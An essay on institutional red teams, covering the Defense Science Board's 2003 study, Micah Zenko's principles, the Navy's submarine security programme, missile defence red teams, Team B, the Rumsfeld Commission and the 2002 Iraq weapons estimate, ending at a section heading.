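# When Institutional Red Teams Succeed and How They Are Neutralized

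## What an institutional red team does and where it can fail

An institutional red team is a group that an organisation sets up or hires to challenge its own plans, defences, beliefs or products. Some act as an adversary and try to carry a fake bomb past an airport checkpoint, break into a computer network, or beat a military unit in an exercise. Others act as critics and search a war plan or an intelligence estimate for weak assumptions. Armed forces, intelligence agencies, regulators and private companies use red teams, as do frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

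Red teaming is older than its name. For centuries the Catholic Church appointed a devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood. In *Red Team*, a Council on Foreign Relations book launch transcript, the policy scholar Micah Zenko traces the "red" to the Soviet Red Army. The earliest example he could find is from 1963, when a columnist described the "devil's advocates" Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was using on a procurement question.

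Zenko's case for red teams is that people who work together every day come to think alike, and that those who still disagree mostly keep quiet because they expect nothing to change. A red team is meant to get around both problems, but its findings can be correct and still change nothing.

### Definition and types

*The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) contains the definition of a red team that fits the widest range of cases. It was published by the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. An enterprise establishes a red team to challenge aspects of its own plans, programmes and assumptions. Deliberate challenge separates red teaming from other management tools, though the Board conceded that the boundary is not sharp. The Board's chairman called the Defense Department's record with red teams "mixed at best".

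The definition covers three types. A surrogate adversary plays the enemy or a competitor, as the Army's opposing force does when it fights visiting units at the National Training Center. A devil's advocate criticises the organisation's assumptions and sometimes offers alternatives. The Defense Science Board's example is the 1998 commission on the ballistic missile threat under Donald Rumsfeld, which examined the same data as the intelligence agencies and came to different conclusions. Congress created that commission by law, so it does not quite fit the definition. The third type is a source of independent judgment outside the normal process, such as an advisory board of experienced people, like the Defense Science Board itself, that a leader uses as a sounding board.

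Usage of the term "red team" varies. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) calls a team that takes on an adversary's viewpoint a "red cell" and reserves "red team" for the critics. The distinction matters because organisations take to one job more readily than the other. Zenko, in *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners*, observed that military commands assign many analysts to think like the enemy and no more than a handful to find flaws in the command's own campaign plan.

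### Independence, access and authority

The blue team is the people who own or defend whatever the red team is challenging. Independence is the red team's freedom to choose its tests and report its findings without the blue team's control. Access is the information, systems, people and time the red team gets. There is a trade-off between independence and access, and the Defense Science Board thought much of the difficulty of red teaming lies in managing it. A red team close to the blue team learns how things really work but may absorb its loyalties, while a more distant one stays detached but may know too little to say anything useful. One Marine Corps red teamer told Zenko that his team had been like children at the kids' table, in a separate room in a separate building. The Board's best example of a team with both independence and access is the US Navy's programme for finding weaknesses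 in its own missile submarines.

A red team also needs a sponsor, the senior person who commissions it, protects it and is expected to act on its findings. The UK Ministry of Defence makes the sponsor responsible for setting the "exam question", the scope and, where necessary, the team's authority to do the work. Findings pass through a reporting line, the chain of people between the team and someone who can act. Anyone in that chain who is responsible for the problem has a motive to soften the finding. To address this, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff advised in a 2016 doctrine note that different people should approve the products of the red team and the intelligence staff, even when both study the same problem (summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*). The last step is remediation, which means fixing what the team found and checking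 that the fix worked.

Most red teams have only advisory authority, the right to state a view that the decision maker may set aside. Blocking authority is the right to stop a launch or release until someone resolves the objection or formally overrules it. The military literature firmly favors advisory authority. The Defense Science Board wrote, in a memorandum drafted for the Secretary of Defense to sign, that "Red teams are not an oversight function." Zenko's list of worst practices in *Red Team*, as summarized by Begley (2016), includes letting a red team make the decision. One good reason for this limit is that people fall in love with plans they have made, as Zenko says, so a red team that took over the plan would soon need another red team to challenge it. But this argument is about who designs the plan, and it has less force against a narrow power to halt something dangerous.

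Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, proposes an arrangement between the two. Commanders would keep full authority over the decision, but they would have to hear the red team's findings, and planners would have to write down their reasons for setting any aside. She takes the model from a 2015 rule for US intelligence agencies, which requires analysts to present credible alternatives and document why they rejected them.

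### The steps from challenge to change

For a challenge to matter, seven things have to happen in order:

1. Someone commissions it.
2. The team gets access to what it needs.
3. The test is honest, so that the result could embarrass the people who asked for it.
4. The team reports what it found.
5. A person with the power to change things receives the finding.
6. That person acts.
7. Someone checks the fix.

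A challenge must get through all seven steps, so it can easily fail even when each step is fairly reliable. If each step worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, fewer than half of all challenges would get to the end. In practice the steps are not independent, because a sponsor who wants the answer will usually secure several of them at once, and one who doesn't can block nearly any of them.

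The first step fails more often than one might expect. After his book came out, Zenko spent six months giving talks to officials, commanders and executives, and came away persuaded that leaders praise dissent in the abstract but rarely cultivate it. They believe they already know what is going on, or that someone will warn them in time, so they see no reason to commission a challenge.

The third step failed in a Japanese war game in May 1942. According to the Defense Science Board, the Combined Fleet's headquarters spent four days testing its plans for Midway and later operations. Rear Admiral Ugaki, who presided, overruled the umpires when they ruled against the Japanese side. Someone asked how the carrier force would respond if enemy carriers appeared on its flank. The answer was vague, and nobody prepared for that possibility, which then occurred at Midway. The fourth step also failed,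 because many officers left the game thinking that the plan underestimated the enemy but did not say so. The Board took this account from a 1955 book by two former Japanese officers, who wrote it knowing how the battle had ended.

Gerber's own experience illustrates the fifth. In 2012 and 2013 she served on the red team of US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East. The command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could keep the Taliban from power after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. Her team disputed both assumptions. By Gerber's account, the planners acknowledged the alternatives but had no clear process for writing a contingency plan without an explicit order, and they were not required to show the alternatives to decision-makers. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in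 power until December 2024. This is one participant's recollection, and a formal contingency plan might not have changed either outcome, but it shows an apparently sound finding failing to reach anyone who could use it.

The Defense Science Board cites the Cuban missile crisis as a case in which a red team's finding reached the decision-maker. On 27 October 1962, President Kennedy's advisers were arguing over the State Department's draft reply to a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Kennedy sent his brother Robert and his counsel, Ted Sorensen, into another room to write a rival draft, then compared the two and signed the rival. He had commissioned the challenge and could act on it himself, so the finding didn't have to pass through anyone else, but few red teams work for someone so close to the decision.

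### The Board's causes of failure and conditions for success

Every item in the Defense Science Board's list of typical causes of failure is about the red team itself. The team may not take its assignment seriously; task force members said they had rarely received a clear statement of the objective on the red teams where they had served. The bureaucracy may "capture" the team, or the team may do this to itself by trying to work out what the sponsor really wants. Both lead to co-option, in which a red team comes to share the interests or assumptions of those it is meant to challenge. The team may be too far removed from the decision to matter. It may have too little contact with the blue team and become another sideline critic, of which the Board said the Defense Department already had plenty. Or it may leak its findings and lose the trust of the decision makers. Teams that play an adversary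 can also fail by assuming the enemy thinks as they do, or by being too weak to challenge the blue team.

This list omits the leader who hears the red team's finding and does nothing. The Board addresses that problem only in its conditions for success, where it asks for "top cover", meaning senior support that secures the team's independence and gets its work a serious hearing. It adds that a serious hearing does not imply acceptance, which is sensible, since a leader can weigh a warning properly and still reject it.

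Zenko's book *Red Team* (2015) sets out six principles, which King lists in full in a review also titled *Red Team*. After a decade of practice, Zenko restated the lessons in *Five Things Every Leader Should Know About Red Teaming* (2025). The table compares both versions with the Board's conditions.

| Matter | Conditions of 2003 | Principles of 2015 | Points of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Top cover, sometimes from the highest level | The boss must buy in | No separate point |
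| Position | Independence with accountability; close contact with the blue team | Outside and objective, while inside and aware | Involve a large group from across the organisation |
| People | Unusually careful selection | Fearless sceptics with finesse | Nearly anyone can learn |
| Methods | No separate condition | A big bag of tricks | No separate point |
| Findings | A process for considering them and acting in time | Be willing to hear bad news and act on it | No separate point |
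| Timing and amount | Before major trouble, but no heavy hand too early | Just enough, but no more | As early as possible, and rarely |
| Culture | Perhaps the most important condition | No separate principle | Understand it before choosing a technique |

*2025* also argues that blind spots are bigger than leaders think, because skilled advocates game the internal reviews that should expose them.

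The 2003 and 2015 lists agree closely on leadership, position and what happens to the findings, the three principles Zenko ranked highest at the Council on Foreign Relations launch. Neither list includes the seventh step, a check that the fix worked. Zenko and the Board disagree on timing. Zenko now wants the challenge as soon as anyone can evaluate the concept, while the Board feared that a heavy-handed red team would kill promising ideas too early. The 2025 version also recommends large, inclusive exercises, partly because they win employees' support for the eventual decision. That support may well help an organisation carry out its strategy, but winning it is a different purpose from finding out whether the strategy is wrong, and a workshop that serves both purposes could easily drift towards winning support.

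Leaders can also use a red team for legitimation, making a decision look well tested when the team's findings could not have changed it. Begley reports Zenko's view that some executives hire a red team so that they can point to their due diligence if the strategy fails. Zenko advises leaders not to commission a red team if they will ignore its findings, because staff will notice and become discouraged.

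### Culture or procedure

The Defense Science Board suspected that culture matters most. It argued that red teaming thrives where an organisation values internal criticism, and that the organisations that most need a red team often have a culture hostile to one. It expected changing the culture to do much more than trying to institutionalise red teaming or put someone in charge of it. This is plausible but hard to test, because an observer who already knows that a red team succeeded will tend to find that the culture was open. An appendix to the board's report also casts doubt on this view by noting that a supposedly deep-seated cultural problem can turn out to be largely a lack of leadership.

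Gerber instead thinks dissent fails because institutions lack a process for handling it, and that rules about who must hear a finding and who must answer it would prevent much of that failure. Whether she is right depends mainly on whether people in a hostile culture would follow such rules in substance or only as a formality.

The fate of the Board's own advice fits either view. In 2003 the Board asked for a best-practice guide and for red teaming to be taught at military colleges. The Army opened a red-team school in 2004. Yet *Capability Surprise* (John and Stein, 2010), the report of a later Board study, again called for best-practice guides and attention in military education, and for red teaming "as the norm instead of the exception". According to *Maximize Your Returns* (Oren, 2026), the Army stopped funding the school in October 2021 and moved its $2.5 million to other priorities.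 The school may have lost its funding because the culture never changed, or because a small school with no rule backing it was easy to cut.

### What the advice rests on

All of this advice comes from experience. The Board's task force drew on historical examples, briefings from existing red teams and its members' service on such teams. Zenko's book draws on 17 case studies and more than 200 interviews, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Think Like the Enemy, Urges Zenko in New Book on Red Teams* (2015). Neither the task force nor Zenko compared similar plans with and without a red team, or similar red teams with and without a supportive boss.

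Evidence of this kind can show how a step can fail, but it is much weaker on how often each step fails and which condition matters most. Disasters draw attention to warnings that leaders ignored, while few people write about a red team that was wrong and was rightly overruled. The witnesses also have interests of their own. Zenko told his launch audience that consultants tell only success stories and blame the client for the failures; he has since become a partner at the consultancy McChrystal Group, where he does this work. Oren cites a retired general who credits red-team analysis with helping an American division succeed in Panama in 1989, but the United States would very probably have won that campaign without it.

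According to the Defense Science Board, the Air Force's red team used a more modest measure, counting a success when its data changed a development plan or a purchase. Outsiders can observe such a change, but it doesn't show whether the plan or purchase improved. In January 2026 Gerber was still asking the military to study which forms of red teaming work best, and under what conditions.

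## US Navy and missile defence red teams: independence combined with access

A red team assessing a secret weapon will find it hard to gain access without losing independence, because the people who can explain how the weapon works are usually the people the team is challenging. If the team keeps its distance, the programme's managers can easily dismiss whatever it finds by saying that it never saw the real design.

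The right level of access depends on what the sponsor wants to know. The Defense Science Board called the level of access "a control variable", something a sponsor can set. A team assessing what a foreign engineer could learn from public sources should be told very little, while a team judging whether an enemy can hear a submarine needs the submarine's noise measurements. US defence programmes have tried both approaches, with different results.

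### The Navy's submarine security programme

Ballistic missile submarines deter an attack only while the enemy cannot find them. In 1968 John S. Foster Jr., then the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, proposed a separate budget line for keeping them safe. The Navy already employed specialists in detecting Soviet submarines, but Foster did not want them to do this job as well. *APL's Submarine Security Program*, a 1992 history by Holmboe and Seymour, quotes his concern that people who worked on both offence and defence might "gravitate to one position to the detriment of the other". He expected competition between separate groups to get the best out of both.

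The Navy set up the programme between 1969 and 1971 and gave the technical work to the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University. The programme had access from the start. The laboratory had helped develop the Polaris missile system that the submarines carried and held a large store of data on how they operated, and the first programme manager was the Navy office responsible for the missiles. Independence had to come from elsewhere, and part of it came from the number of bodies and officials following the work. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reviewed and guided it, the Defense Science Board provided technical oversight, and the Chief of Naval Operations and an assistant secretary of the Navy also took an interest.

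It also helped that the laboratory's instructions were to go by what the laws of physics permit, with minimal regard for cost, whereas an ordinary threat assessment starts from what the adversary has visibly done. Its staff compared each trace that a submarine might leave, such as sound, a magnetic signal or a disturbance of the water, with the natural background. They listed what nobody yet knew, worked on it in theory, in the laboratory and at sea, and then judged whether a detection system was feasible with current technology. If it was, they looked for a remedy in new equipment or different tactics; otherwise they documented the result and closed the case, though they might reopen it later.

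Settling the matter usually required full-scale tests. In 1976, for instance, a submarine fitted with probes took measurements in the Sargasso Sea for the laboratory. Rear Admiral R. H. Wertheim, who directed the missile office in the 1970s, said that "in the absence of understanding, any theory is a threat," and the remark hung in one of the laboratory's hallways.

The programme also had a way to turn findings into fixes. In 1985 the Navy added a companion programme to develop countermeasures for the problems the laboratory had raised, and by 1992 several of the resulting systems were moving into full-scale engineering. Laboratory staff also reviewed patrol records to see whether crews were following the tactical guidance. This is close to checking that fixes have been carried out, a step most published advice leaves out. One weakness is that the same laboratory led both the search for flaws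 and the work on countermeasures, so it was partly assessing its own work.

The programme's focus changed with the threat. In the mid-1980s, according to the Defense Science Board, it turned towards evaluating the intelligence agencies' findings. During the Cold War the submarines had to stay safe for hours, long enough to deter a nuclear exchange, and afterwards planners began to consider periods of days or months. A smaller fleet also made each submarine more valuable. Holmboe and Seymour expected concern to shift from the loss of the whole force to the loss of one or two submarines, especially near American ports, and by 2003 the programme was working on terrorism and security in port.

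The program still exists. HigherGov's budget listing, *SSBN Security Technology Program*, shows spending of $30.7 million in 2014 and a request for $63.3 million for fiscal 2026. The money now also covers attack submarines and undersea cables, so not all of the growth has gone to the original task.

The Board credited this long life to principles that had hardly changed since the beginning, including a national purpose that everyone recognised, stable funding, highly competent people and the independence to criticise. The team had access to the details of the submarine programme, which the Board considered vital for this kind of work. It had strong relations with the intelligence agencies without being subordinate to them. It answered directly to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management who had the power to order corrective action.

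That last principle probably does the most to reconcile independence with access. A team with deep access already depends on the programme for its information, and it would have little independence left if it also depended on the programme's managers to pass on its findings. A senior official outside the management line gives the team someone else to report to, and an official who can order a fix does not have to persuade the managers first.

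The two accounts differ slightly here, since Holmboe and Seymour say the missile office managed the programme at the outset. They may be describing different periods. Holmboe worked for the programme in the Office of the Chief of Naval Operations from 1984 to 1987, so at least part of it was based outside the missile office by then.

The evidence that the programme worked comes mostly from people connected to it. Holmboe managed the laboratory's part of the programme, the Board had overseen it from its early days, and Foster sat on the Board's 2003 task force. The technical results are classified, and neither account gives an example of the senior official ordering a fix over the managers' objections.

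The programme also had advantages that few red teams have. Its questions were about physics, so a test at sea could settle an argument that the higher-ranking person might otherwise have won. It also had what the Board called a "shadow" customer, the Navy's submarine hunters. A method that could find American submarines might also find Soviet ones, so they wanted to know about it even when the news was bad for the missile fleet.

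### Missile defence teams at a greater distance

By 2003, the Missile Defense Agency and its predecessors had used red teams for almost two decades, mainly to anticipate the decoys and other devices an attacker might add to a missile to get its warhead past the defences. The Defense Science Board praised these red teams much less than the Navy's.

Some of the teams studied what an adversary might build in response to an American defence, typically with very little contact with the defence's designers. The countermeasures they described mostly became "evaluate-to" threats, which engineers use to assess a system. The intelligence agencies supplied the "design-to" threats, which the system must be built to defeat. The Board judged that the red teams' threats had little effect on the programme by comparison. Their work may have been good, but it entered the process at a point where it could only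 be used to assess a design.

Other teams looked for weaknesses in the defensive system itself, including its designers' assumptions about the threat. This work requires a continuous, detailed exchange between the red and blue teams. The Board's impression was that the agency, despite good intentions, had found this exchange hard to achieve and sustain, though the Board did not say why. The agency's director was trying to achieve it by limiting the work to certain critical issues and using a high-profile "white team" as a go-between. One difference from the Navy is that the person pushing for the exchange headed the agency whose system was being tested, and the Board's account mentions no outside official with power over the programme.

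The agency also deliberately used a team with no inside knowledge. Its members were all British citizens who had no contact with the American programme and tried to learn as much as they could about it from unclassified American sources and from foreign ones.

A better-known experiment was the Countermeasures Hands-On Program at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico. A 1992 Defense Science Board task force had worried that the missile defence organisation was neglecting relatively unsophisticated countermeasures that a poorer country might manage. The programme brought in about half a dozen young officers and civil servants with recent engineering degrees for each mission and gave them a problem but no classified information. They designed countermeasures and often built them, using commercial software and electronics and standard machine tools. The programme completed more than a dozen missions,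 and several of the devices, some of them scaled down, worked in flight tests. Even so, the Board could not tell whether the programme had much impact on missile defence.

A working device built by beginners shows that a country without a large weapons industry could make it, but not whether it would fool the real defence, since its builders don't know what the real sensors measure. Someone with inside knowledge has to test it against the system. If nobody has that duty, the programme's engineers can admire the ingenuity and change nothing, and something like this may have happened at Kirtland.

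The missile defence version closed in 2003. By then the Air Force had a successor for space systems. *Unique mission focuses on exposing systems' vulnerabilities* (Kleiman, 2006), written from inside the service's public affairs office, describes how four junior officers spent about four months on a system they knew nothing about, searching public sources and sometimes coaxing information out of staff by telephone. Each mission had a new team, to avoid the habit of assuming that an enemy would act as Americans would.

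The successor had one clear advantage over the original, because a particular customer received a briefing halfway through and a full report at the end. Kleiman writes that the teams succeeded more often than not, but success meant exposing a weakness, and he gives no example of a customer fixing one. The programme's chief, John Holbrook, said his teams complemented traditional vulnerability analysis rather than replacing it, which seems about right for any team kept at this distance.

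### Team B and the selection of its members

Giving outsiders full access to secret material may avoid the trade-off between independence and access, but it then matters who chooses the outsiders. This became a problem in 1976, when the United States tried the approach with its estimates of Soviet nuclear forces.

The estimates were National Intelligence Estimates, the joint judgments that the intelligence agencies prepare for the president. In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, proposed a rival analysis because it thought the estimates understated Soviet progress. Foster, the founder of the submarine programme, was one of three members who examined the estimates for the board. The CIA's director, William Colby, delayed the proposal, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it in 1976. That was an election year, and President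 Ford faced a strong challenge from the right of his own party (Los Angeles Times, 1993).

There were three outside teams. Two worked on technical questions, and the third, led by Richard Pipes of Harvard, worked on Soviet objectives. The name "Team B" usually refers to the third. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) describes the technical exchanges as the most rewarding part of the exercise, with real give-and-take between the two sides.

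Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states that the organisers "deliberately selected" analysts known to take a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The analysts' task was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates allowed. They had twelve weeks, which they admitted was too short.

Team B concluded that a good case could be made. It argued that the estimates relied too heavily on technical intelligence, such as satellite photographs, and neglected what Soviet writings revealed about strategy. It said the estimators had filled the gap by "mirror-imaging", or crediting Soviet leaders with the motives Americans would have in their place. Team B held that the Soviet leadership was seeking strategic superiority and believed that a nuclear war could be fought and won. It saw a possible near-term threat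 peaking between about 1980 and 1983.

Team B's forecasts look poor in hindsight. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. *Team B Intelligence Coups* (Mitchell, 2006), a critical study by a scholar of argumentation, puts the actual number at 235. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) examines the larger fear that the Soviet Union could disable American forces in a first strike. It argues that the outcome of such an attack would have been highly uncertain and the American deterrent formidable, so even a theoretical first-strike capability probably could not have produced tangible political gains.

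Team B's reasoning is clearest in its treatment of submarine detection. The official estimates gave the Soviet Union little chance of being able to track American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. As Mitchell recounts, Team B had no hard evidence of Soviet systems that detected submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that some might already be in service. The Navy's laboratory was investigating such methods in the same years. Like Team B, it didn't wait for intelligence to confirm a threat, but it could test a suspected method at sea and find out that it didn't work, which Team B had no way to do in its twelve weeks.

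The team's criticism of the estimators' methods held up much better. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), a draft CIA staff review, complained that the team's alternative view was "asserted, not documented", but supported much of its criticism. After re-examining estimates since 1960, the reviewers agreed that mirror-imaging had misled the agencies, which had expected the Soviet Union to settle for rough equality in missiles even though written evidence available at the time suggested otherwise. They did not accept that political pressure explained the errors.

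The senators who reviewed the exercise disagreed about whether the choice of members had spoiled it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the selection had "predetermined" the outcome. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the experiment little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought the selection perfectly reasonable. He argued that a review meant to find out why past estimates went wrong should use people who had disagreed with them, just as a review in 1962 would have used people who doubted the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee was judging the quality of two rival analyses while refusing to say which was correct.

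Moynihan has a point, because alternative analysis, which deliberately builds the case for an explanation other than the accepted one, needs people willing to make that case. But readers then have to treat the result as one side's case, and the sponsors commissioned no team to argue that Soviet aims were more modest than estimated. The team's members were chosen because they already held the alternative view, so their agreement with each other added very little evidence for it. The agencies made matters worse by sending relatively junior analysts to debate well-known and articulate opponents.

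Sources also disagree about how much influence Team B had. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. But the Senate committee rejected a newspaper's claim that the challenge had reversed the 1976 estimate, and the staff reviewers thought the agencies had been slowly changing their views for years as they reappraised the evidence.

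The team's political influence is easier to see. Details leaked to the press against the express directions of Bush and the advisory board's chairman, and the Senate committee could not establish who leaked them. Moynihan observed that within about a year the team's view of Soviet intentions had gone "from heresy to respectability". Mitchell argues that the leaks gave opponents of détente a platform and that the episode laid the political groundwork for President Reagan's missile defence programme. The leaks probably made people inside the agencies trust Team B less, but they also brought its conclusions to a much larger audience.

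### The Rumsfeld Commission

Two decades later Congress used the same approach, with a broader choice of members, to assess which countries might soon be able to hit the United States with ballistic missiles. According to the Rumsfeld Commission's *Executive Summary of the Report* (1998), the party leaders in both houses nominated the nine commissioners, and the Director of Central Intelligence appointed them. The law also called on him and the Secretary of Defense to give the commission "full and timely cooperation", so access did not depend on goodwill alone. CBS News reported at the time that the panel's recommendations were unanimous.

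The sponsors may still have had an answer in mind, even though the nominations were bipartisan. Representative Floyd Spence, who worked on the commission's charter, said afterwards that Clinton administration officials had resisted his "Team B" approach and that he was glad he had not listened. Paul Wolfowitz, who had served on Team B's advisory panel, was one of the nine commissioners.

The commission reported in July 1998 that the United States might have little or no warning before a hostile state deployed a long-range missile. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, the commission reasoned that such states were not following the long development cycles of the Cold War powers and that foreign help could speed them up. The CIA's director, George Tenet, defended his agency's longer timeline for countries other than Russia, China and North Korea. Spring (1998), *The Rumsfeld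 Commision Corrects Faulty Assesment*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, welcomed the report for correcting an official error.

The commission had no mandate to recommend a response to the threat, but supporters of missile defence immediately used its findings. According to Mitchell, the commission gave the Republican campaign for a national missile defence much of its momentum. He also considers its findings wrong. Readers took the report to mean that North Korea and Iran were about five years from an intercontinental missile, but neither had one in 2003. Mitchell quotes Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence officer, who called the predictions "dead wrong". North Korea did not flight-test an intercontinental missile until 2017.

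A defender can fairly answer that the commission's main claim was about warning, not dates. But that claim is very hard to test, because a country that builds no missile provides no evidence of how much warning there would have been if it had. So this defence answers the charge of error but gives little reason to think the commission was right.

In 2003 the Defense Science Board judged that the commission had perhaps influenced the running of the missile defence programme more than any other outside red team. The Board also credited it with making the organisation more willing to accept later red team work that went beyond cautious extrapolation from what intelligence had already observed. The Board's chairman, William Schneider, had been one of the nine commissioners, and the Board was advising Donald Rumsfeld as Secretary of Defense. The Board's report came out in September 2003, just after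 the five years covered by the forecast had passed, and did not discuss whether the forecast had come true.

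## The 2002 Iraq weapons estimate: a challenge that was never commissioned

Team B and the Rumsfeld Commission both attacked official estimates for understating a threat. The official estimate of October 2002 overstated the threat from Iraq's weapons, and nobody commissioned a red team to challenge it.

The 2002 Iraq estimate, like those Team B challenged, was a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most authoritative kind of judgment. Each estimate formally belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence, then George Tenet, who headed both the CIA and the intelligence agencies as a group. Other agencies could try to persuade him or print a dissent, but could not outvote him. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes a procedure that normally included some outside challenge. After the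 agencies agreed on a draft, a panel of experts usually reviewed it, and the finished estimate summarised the views of outside experts.

The October 2002 estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and was developing a drone, probably to spread biological agents. It put the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons and the earliest date for a nuclear weapon at 2007. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for the weapons, found no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991, no biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones. Almost the only correct judgment in the estimate was that Iraq had missiles that exceeded the United Nations range limit, according to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the report by a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles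 Robb.

### Three weeks and no outside review

The agencies had never written an estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. In September 2002, as Congress debated military action, several senators asked for one. By the morning of 12 September, Tenet had told the official in charge to begin. Because time was short, the official and three colleagues built the text largely from papers the agencies had already written. They sent the agencies a first draft on 23 September, held one all-day meeting with analysts on 25 September and circulated a second draft the next day. The agency heads approved the estimate on 1 October, and it was printed that day.

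An estimate typically took three to six months. To meet the schedule for this one, the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, dropped the peer review and the outside panel. Its vice chairman told the Senate Intelligence Committee that having four senior officers on the project was a "virtual peer review". He said outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus" because there was "nobody out there with different views". Inside the government, however, there was disagreement, and the estimate included dissents from the State Department's intelligence bureau, the Energy Department and the Air Force.

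The committee did not think the rush had caused any of the fundamental errors. Several analysts said that more time would have improved the wording but not changed their conclusions. "None of the bottom lines we would have changed," said a CIA specialist in chemical weapons. This testimony is weaker than it sounds, because the analysts were predicting how they would have responded to a challenge that nobody had put to them. An Energy Department analyst regretted losing the usual months of meetings, with "a little bit of blood on the floor". The agencies could have started sooner, as they had been arguing about the most important piece of nuclear evidence since the spring of 2001.

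### Why the agencies left their red teams unused

The agencies already had formal methods for challenging their own assumptions, including red teams, devil's advocacy and other kinds of alternative analysis. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that they used none of these to question whether Iraq had active weapons programmes. It attributed this to groupthink, saying the presumption that the programmes existed was so strong that nobody saw a need to test it. Managers who might have ordered a challenge shared the presumption with their analysts.

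This explanation is partly circular, because the committee treats the absence of a red team as both a sign and a result of the presumption. But the committee also had other signs of it. Officers who recruited spies were told to find out how much Iraq was producing and where it hid the stocks, but not whether it had any. Analysts tended to assume that sources who denied the programmes existed were lying or ignorant. They also took Iraq's use of front companies as a sign of guilt, although Iraq bought ordinary legal goods the same way.

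*Collection and Analysis on Iraq* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), a review by former senior intelligence officers commissioned for the CIA, similarly found no intelligence product that questioned the basic assumptions. The review describes a long list of information needs that a CIA-run weapons centre published at about the same time as the estimate. The list showed in great detail how much the agencies did not know, but it was meant to fill in details about programmes that everyone assumed were active, and nobody treated the gaps as a reason to doubt that the programmes existed.

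Senior officials did commission challenges on a related subject that summer. The Defense Department's policy office thought the CIA was playing down links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, so its staff reviewed the intelligence and prepared a rival briefing, which they gave to the Secretary of Defense and then to Tenet. Tenet later said he "didn't think much of it", but he postponed a CIA paper so the two sides could meet and argue. The CIA itself had published a paper in June 2002 that was, in its own words, "purposefully aggressive" in looking for such links.

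So the government knew how to organise a challenge, and officials listened to one that had a powerful sponsor. But the sponsors wanted to know whether the agencies were missing a threat, and no sponsor of similar rank asked whether they were exaggerating one. Two earlier failures help to explain why. The agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and had failed to detect the plot of 11 September 2001.

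### The aluminium tubes

The estimate's main evidence for a revived nuclear programme was Iraq's attempt to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. UN resolutions prohibited the purchase whatever its purpose. The CIA believed the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope needed for a bomb. It published this view on 10 April 2001.

The Energy Department, which had the government's nuclear experts, replied the next day that a conventional military use was more likely. The tubes were only half the diameter of the centrifuge that Iraq had tested in 1990, and the buyers were haggling over the price and collecting quotes from several suppliers, which looked more like an ordinary arms purchase than a secret nuclear one. By 9 May the department had found that the tubes fitted 81-millimetre rockets. Iraq had previously bought similar tubes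 to make these rockets, and still had more than 66,000 of those tubes in 1996.

The Senate Intelligence Committee collected the dimensions:

| | Tubes Iraq sought in 2001 | Rocket tubes Iraq declared in 1996 | Closest Zippe centrifuge rotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | 332 mm |
| Outside diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | 76.2 mm |
| Inside diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | 74.2 mm |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 1 mm |
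| Material | 7075-T6 aluminium | 7075-T6 aluminium | 2000-series aluminium |

The last column describes a laboratory machine designed by the centrifuge pioneer Gernot Zippe. In July 2001 the CIA reported that the tubes matched a Zippe design, though only the inside diameter is close. A comparison chart in the estimate gave Zippe's walls as up to 2.8 mm thick and left out the rocket tubes. Energy Department analysts had asked Zippe, who told them his walls were never thicker than 1 mm.

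The CIA had better arguments than this. Iraq had specified the tubes more precisely than a rocket seemed to require, had tried to hide that it was the buyer, and had been unusually persistent in seeking suppliers. The CIA also had a report that Saddam Hussein was personally following the purchase. The National Ground Intelligence Center, the agency responsible for analysing conventional ground weapons, supported the CIA and called the tubes a poor choice for rockets.

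Someone in the government could have answered each of these arguments. American rocket engineers told the committee that the tubes were "perfectly usable" for rockets and that an inexperienced designer would tend to demand too much precision. Rockets in several countries commonly used the alloy, including an Italian model that Iraq was copying. The ground weapons centre's analyst had not known the Italian rocket's specifications and had read none of the Energy Department's papers.

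Analysts who disagreed about the tubes rarely had a chance to answer each other's arguments. Between July 2001 and July 2002 the CIA produced at least nine more assessments that discussed the tubes, but most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts elsewhere could not see them. Tenet testified that he did not learn of the dispute until mid-September 2002. The estimate then attributed the centrifuge theory to "most agencies". Two of those agencies mainly collected intelligence, and the four that analysed all the available sources were evenly divided. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency believed the tubes were for centrifuges, while the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they probably were not.

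### A second opinion in one day

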